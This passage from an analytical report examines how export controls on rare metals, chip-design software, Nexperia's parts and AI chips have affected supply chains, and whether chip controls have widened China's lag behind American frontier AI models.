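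Chinese firms also export less than the rules allow. According to 王, some suppliers with licences still refuse to ship because they fear that customers will resell to banned users. American suppliers similarly dropped Chinese customers that Washington had not restricted. Yttrium has become such a valuable bargaining tool that Home (2026), in *How obscure yttrium became a global flashpoint*, expected it to be high on the agenda when Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in September.

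### A forecast from centrality

When China announced the gallium and germanium licences, the Dutch bank Rabobank tried to work out who would suffer. Its *Network effects of a shock to the semiconductor industry* uses an OECD table of trade between 45 industries in 67 economies and gives each of the 3,015 industry–country pairs an eigenvector centrality score. This measure is related to Katz–Bonacich centrality and is high for pairs whose trading partners also score highly. The electronics sectors of the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were fairly central, so Rabobank expected the Chinese controls, along with new Dutch limits on ASML, to affect the wider economy.

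More than three years later, the clearest shortages are among makers of lenses, lasers and coatings. Prices of wafers, tungsten gas and other chip materials have risen, but Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging*, attributes this to strong demand and conflict in the Middle East as well as to the Chinese controls. Rabobank scored the industries that buy the metals on how widely a shortage would spread once it started, but the scores do not predict whether buyers will run out.

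### Five weeks without design software

Design software is a small cost for the chip industry, but its three main sellers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens's Mentor, are among the best-connected firms in the 122-firm map. Akimitsu puts the top three sellers' combined market share at 74 percent.

In late May 2025 BIS told the three companies that they needed licences to sell to China. Synopsys, which had earned about 16 percent of its revenue there the previous year, withdrew its financial forecast. On 2 July BIS cancelled the requirement as part of a truce in which China agreed to ease its controls on exports of rare earths, which, like design software, make up a tiny part of their buyers' costs.

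Five weeks was too short to show how long substitution would take, because designers whose licence keys had months left could keep working. Chinese firms such as Empyrean sell tools for some design steps, but a full replacement for the most advanced chips would probably take years. Foundries prepare their design kits for the American programs, so a new program also needs the foundries' cooperation. As with Android, the suppliers are hard to replace partly because of their many connections. Despite the short duration, Synopsys told investors in September that the restrictions had disrupted the start of new designs in China. It was explaining disappointing results and also blamed a large foundry customer, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

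Lin argues that software and circuit designs are easier to transfer than machines, and that design may be difficult to control for long. This applies more to ordinary chips than to leading-edge ones, for which pirated design software soon goes out of date.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, a company based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other basic chips that cost a few cents each. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of the firm's major decisions, saying that Europe might otherwise lose important technological knowledge and production. Four days later, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. About 70 percent of the chips from Nexperia's European wafer plants went to China for packaging, so much of its output was stuck there.

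If a car contains 500 such parts at two cents each, they cost $10, or 0.03 percent of the price of a $30,000 car. Within a month of the Chinese ban, Honda had stopped a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Infineon, Onsemi and others make similar parts, but carmakers need months to test a replacement before using it, and many had only weeks of stock.

China began to exempt civilian orders in November, and the Dutch government suspended its own measure on 19 November. The company's European side had meanwhile stopped sending wafers to the Chinese packaging plant, which began looking for Chinese wafers. In February 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into the company's management.

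Nexperia has little to do with AI accelerators, but it is the clearest example of a cheap input stopping production. The company had several competitors and no special technology. Replacing its parts would have taken only a few months, but stocks ran out sooner. The dispute also suggests that control over knowledge is hard to separate from control over goods, since the Dutch government acted partly to keep know-how in Europe and then lost access to the finished parts.

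### Parts for tools instead of finished tools

Some American policymakers want to apply the same idea to chipmaking equipment by restricting the lenses, lasers, valves and pumps inside the machines. BIS has required licences since October 2022 for American items that will help make chipmaking equipment in China, but many parts come from Japanese and German firms that the rule does not cover. The House committee that investigated ASML's sales recommended controls on components that Chinese companies could use to build their own tools.

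The best argument for controlling components is that it counteracts the incentive a ban on finished tools gives China to build its own. In the earlier example, a ban in 2027 stopped advanced production from 2029 and brought Chinese scanners forward from 2038 to 2034. If a ban on lenses and other critical parts added four years to the Chinese project, the gap in production would last nine years instead of five. Component makers would also lose far less business than ASML would under the MATCH Act. A government could let ASML go on selling scanners while denying parts to its Chinese imitators, which would keep Chinese fabs dependent on ASML for longer. Under that strategy, however, Chinese chip production would continue to grow in the meantime.

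Most components are harder to control than scanners, though. Many industries use vacuum pumps and valves, so an exporter often cannot tell where one will end up. Small parts are easy to hoard and smuggle, and the team behind the Shenzhen EUV prototype bought some of its parts second-hand through intermediaries. More countries make components than scanners, so more governments would have to agree on controls.

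A high market share is also a poor guide to which parts to restrict. Lin lists several inputs that few countries sell but that are fairly simple to make. Japan has 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, the robots that move wafers, which gives a concentration score by country of at least 7,744, close to the 8,100 for TSMC's packaging. But wafer handlers are relatively simple, and the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China already make some. The same is true of furnaces for growing silicon crystals, which are also low in value. A ban on such products would probably lead firms that already have the skill to add capacity, as happened with hydrogen fluoride.

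Wafer bonders, the tools that join wafers together, may be a better target for export controls. Austria's EV Group has 83 percent of the market and Germany's SUSS MicroTec 13 percent, and Lin suggests that policymakers look at these tools again. The strongest case for controls is Zeiss's scanner optics, which are much too specialised to pass as ordinary industrial parts.

### Nine controls compared

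The table compares these cases with the controls on lithography, foundries and accelerators. "Governments needed" is the number of governments that would have to act to cut off the main sources of supply. The United States counts as one government where its foreign direct product rule binds foreign firms.

| Restricted input | Supplier's position in the 122-firm map | Substitution time | Stocks | Governments needed | Knowledge lost | Effect on output |
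|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML, 8th | More than ten years | None | One | Years of experience in running them | Chinese chips held near seven nanometres |
| Immersion scanners | ASML, 8th | Into the 2030s for advanced chips | About 340 machines, many good for 15 years | Two | Little while servicing continues | Small so far |
| TSMC's chips for Huawei | 1st | About three years, for an older process | Months | One | Design kits | Huawei fell about five years behind |
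| Nvidia accelerators | 7th | Partial replacements already on sale | Varies | One | Almost none about making chips | Fewer and weaker chips |
| Hydrogen fluoride for Korea | No score | Months | Some reserves | At least three | None | None clearly visible |
| Germanium for Japan | No score | Years | About a year | One | None | Delays in making lasers |
| Yttrium for Japan | No score | Until 2027 or 2028 | Unknown, perhaps months | One | None | Coating makers hit first |
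| Design software | 2nd to 4th | Years | Until the keys expire | One | Updates and support | Some delayed designs in five weeks |
| Nexperia's parts | No score | Months | Weeks | One | None | Car plants stopped within a month |

Centrality predicts the results poorly. ASML has the same score in the first two rows, yet the results for its EUV scanners and its immersion scanners were nearly opposite. Substitution time is the best single predictor in the table. It clearly fails only for the immersion scanners, where stocks explain the failure. Subtracting stocks from substitution time, as the delay rule does, also fits Nexperia, where a shortfall of a few months was enough to stop production.

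This comparison is biased because observers estimated several of the substitution times after seeing how the buyer coped, which helps explain why they fit the outcomes. The table is also not a real test of knowledge hubs, because hardly any of the restricted suppliers had been teaching the buyer how to make the product.

Before imposing a control, a government could check whether any firm in the target country already makes a cruder version of the input. Korea had such firms for hydrogen fluoride and needed only to expand them. For scanner optics, China has research teams that have worked for years without matching Zeiss. This difference was visible in advance, but counting each supplier's customers would not have revealed it.

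## Whether chip controls have delayed frontier AI models

Losing access to TSMC put Huawei about five years behind in chips, but Chinese AI models are only four to nine months behind American ones by most estimates. This may mean that chip controls have little effect on models, or that the gap would have been smaller or gone if Chinese developers had been free to buy any chip they wanted.

### How far behind the models are

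Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability score for each model. It measures China's lag as the time between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to match it. It found that since 2023 American companies have developed every model at the frontier, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

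Estimates for 2026 are similar or a little lower. In data up to May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them now Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same figure from Mozilla. In November, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American lead was six to nine months.

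Other analysts compare scores instead of dates. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year but shrank to 6 percent in June. Such percentages can understate the difference between two models when both are near the top of a test. A model that scores 98 percent makes a third as many mistakes as one that scores 94 percent, although the gap is only four points.

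The choice of test matters even more, as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows. Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026 and then published the weights. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The American and British governments then tested how well K3 could carry out cyberattacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

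In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire cited the government tests to dispute Moonshot's claim that it had matched the best American models. The government result is harder to dismiss than results a company reports itself, because a company can choose which benchmarks to publish and train its model for them. But the government result covers only one skill, which developers may not have emphasised in training.

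### The gap in computing capacity

Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) uses this unit to compare one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world.

Huawei doesn't publish the capacity of its Horinger site, in Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof gives a rough upper limit on the computing inside. Cottier and Bye measured the cooling units in satellite images and found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips. Three of the buildings were running. From Huawei's chip sales in the months before each building opened, they estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent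 to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The uncertainty in Horinger's capacity alone gives a range of 3 to 12 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, or 1.7 times its size in August 2026. The world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the world's total would grow sixfold over the same period.

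Comparing two data centres can't establish the gap between two countries, and China might spread its chips over more sites, but national estimates are similar. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. If Chinese capacity grows as fast as the world's, a ninefold gap means China is about 22 months behind in computing, roughly three times its lag in models.

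Export controls cause only part of the computing gap. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that limited capital also holds back Chinese labs, especially start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four main American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, or about $160 billion each, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The controls may cause some of this difference in spending, since investors have less reason to fund a company that can't buy chips.

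Diverted chips make the gap smaller than regulators intended. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the 910C and 600,000 of the 910B by March 2026. Each 910C has two dies and each 910B has one, so those sales required about 2.4 million dies. CSIS estimated that more than two million TSMC dies had reached Huawei. Some must have been defective, and Huawei may not have used them all, but they could account for most of those sales.

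### Routes around the controlled suppliers

Chinese labs can reduce the computing they need by learning from others, and much of that learning does not involve chips, machines or engineers from restricted suppliers.

Published research is open to everyone, and Chinese inventors increasingly draw on Chinese papers. Open model weights save more effort, because a developer who downloads a model can skip the expensive first stage of training. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) compared 189 official open-weight releases with 1,792 models other developers built from them. The best derived models repeatedly matched or beat official ones of similar size. Their advantage was largest among small models and shrank as models grew, so building on open weights helps less at the frontier.

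In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer pays for access to the stronger model instead of repeating all the experiments that produced it. Parrack warns that distillation, or the theft of weights or research secrets, could erase much of the American lead in models overnight. An American company can block suspicious accounts, but it can't stop all such questions while it sells the model to the public. Distillation does little to help a lab surpass the model it copies.

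Renting computing abroad, by contrast, still depends on chips from Nvidia and TSMC. TechSpot reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models this way in foreign-owned data centres. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* describes one such deal in Malaysia. Chinese companies could also rent from data centres inside the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported a bill to restrict both kinds of rental, arguing that closing one would push customers to the other. The November 2026 rule on remote access is too recent to have affected any published model.

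Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and estimates that American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million sold since 2022. If Chinese companies own a ninth as much as the American ones, or 1.8 million, the lowest estimate of rentals would reduce the American advantage from nine to one to about six to one. The highest would give Chinese companies more computing than American ones, which is very unlikely because many other customers use the same clouds. Even a figure in the lower half of the range would change the comparison substantially.

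### Did scarcity help Chinese labs?

Some researchers think the controls pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient and to publish their models. A company that may lose access to foreign chips and software has good reason to want models that run cheaply on whatever hardware it has. If it publishes the weights, other developers will improve the models at their own expense. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also links scarce computing to the spread of efficient open models.

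Jin and colleagues tested part of this argument with data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted how often developers copied, or "forked", projects related to language models in the weeks around four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. After the events, forks rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers they classified as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classified as American. The difference was largest around the chip controls.

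The classification is weak because Jin and colleagues didn't know where the developers were, so they assigned every fork before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. If those times are in UTC, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. The effect of the last event is also hard to isolate, because DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, within five weeks of the new controls.

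Jin and colleagues also found that China's output of papers on efficient AI rose relative to America's after 2022. But they compared numbers of papers, not the share of each country's AI papers that were about efficiency. China's output of AI papers grew quickly in general, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese researchers shifted their attention to efficiency. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations, and they note that both governments were already promoting open-source AI before the main controls.

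The most commonly cited example is DeepSeek, which trained V3 and its reasoning model R1 on Nvidia's H800. It had to work around the H800's slowed links between chips, which supports the efficiency argument. But the H800 was otherwise powerful, so DeepSeek's success is poor evidence of what a lab can do under tight controls.

SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still handled most of DeepSeek's traffic. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. However, the Chinese delivery company Meituan has since said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.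 If those were 910Cs, they would amount to 38,000 H100-equivalents, about half of Horinger's total.

Another problem with the idea that scarcity is an advantage is that American labs can use the methods Chinese labs publish. A published method that halves the cost of training makes it cheaper for everyone to reach a given level of capability, but it doesn't put the Chinese lab ahead, because American labs have more chips to use it on.

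Supporters of the controls therefore agree that Chinese labs have become efficient, but argue that they would be closer to the frontier with more chips. The two views lead to different expectations:

| | If scarcity mainly helped | If scarcity mainly slowed them | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Many new models, mostly open and cheap to run | Few very large models, little effect on small ones | Chinese open releases rose quickly after 2022, and one is the largest anywhere |
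| Large-scale deployment | Users abroad run Chinese models on their own chips | Chinese companies run short of chips for their customers | Both have happened |
| AI-assisted research | Better methods make up for fewer chips | The lag grows as AI does more of the research | No clear sign yet |

The number of models a country produces is the weakest test of the controls' effect, since it can produce many with little computing. Training one large model takes a lot of chips for a few months, while serving hundreds of millions of users needs them continuously. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand in China, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). Chinese models still spread, because data centres full of American chips run them, as Bresnick's *Data centers full of U.S.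 chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) describes. The controls seem to have limited Chinese companies' ability to serve their own models much more than other people's ability to use those models.

AI-assisted research may become the most important of the three, because a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, making its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. In this estimate, research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, because extra experiments partly duplicate one another. Parrack's figure is a rough assumption, and nobody has measured it across labs in the two countries.

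### Why a steady lag settles little

Epoch AI's record of Chinese models' lag starts in 2023, after the first major chip controls, so it has no data from before the controls for comparison. Chinese labs also kept using chips they had bought before each rule took effect. Some of the lag may be a choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that both Beijing's priorities and its shortages have led Chinese developers to pursue goals other than building the most capable model.

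Even a perfect record would be hard to interpret, because copying gets easier the further behind a lab is. Suppose the leading lab makes one month of progress each month. The follower makes s months of progress by its own research, where s is less than one, and also gains c months for every month it lags behind, by reading papers, studying open models and distilling. The lag L stops changing when s + cL = 1, so

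L = (1 − s) / c

With Parrack's estimate, s is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, so a steady lag of seven months implies that c is about 0.067. If the American lab had only twice the follower's computing power instead of 3.5 times, s would rise to about 0.71 under the square-root rule, and the lag would settle at a little over four months. The missing chips would then account for nearly three of the seven months.

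But the lag could also stay at seven months even if the controls set the follower back. Suppose a follower starts with s at 0.71 and c at 0.042, which gives a lag of seven months. Controls then cut s to 0.53, while distillation and open weights raise c to 0.067. The lag is still seven months, but without the controls it would have fallen to about four. Someone who looked only at the lag couldn't tell whether the controls had done nothing or had held it steady.

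Under the formula, the lag could also grow as AI does more research. If extra computing became more useful, so that 3.5 times as much made research 2.7 times as fast, the lag would grow from seven months to about nine with no change in the controls. If American companies halved the follower's gains from copying, the lag would double to 14 months.

### Estimates of a world without the controls

A few estimates from 2025 and 2026 describe what China could have had under looser rules. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processor as an H100, so three million would have about 37 times the capacity of Horinger. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, estimated that a training cluster built from B30As, a version of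 Nvidia's Blackwell chip for the Chinese market, would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimated that proposed changes to the American rules would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

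None of these estimates converts chips into months of model lag, but the formula can do so roughly. If American companies had 16 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies 1.8 million, adding three million H200s to the Chinese total would cut the American advantage from ninefold to about threefold. If each Chinese lab's computing power grew in proportion, the best one would have about three-quarters as much as its American counterpart, and the predicted lag would fall from seven months to about two.

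That is probably an overestimate. Three million chips at $30,000 each would cost $90 billion, more than six times what ByteDance reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Washington allowed the sales. Beijing might also have limited the purchases, as it did with the H20. But chip factories were already at capacity, so, as the Institute for Progress points out, many of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to American and other customers. Looser rules could therefore have narrowed the gap partly by slowing the leaders.
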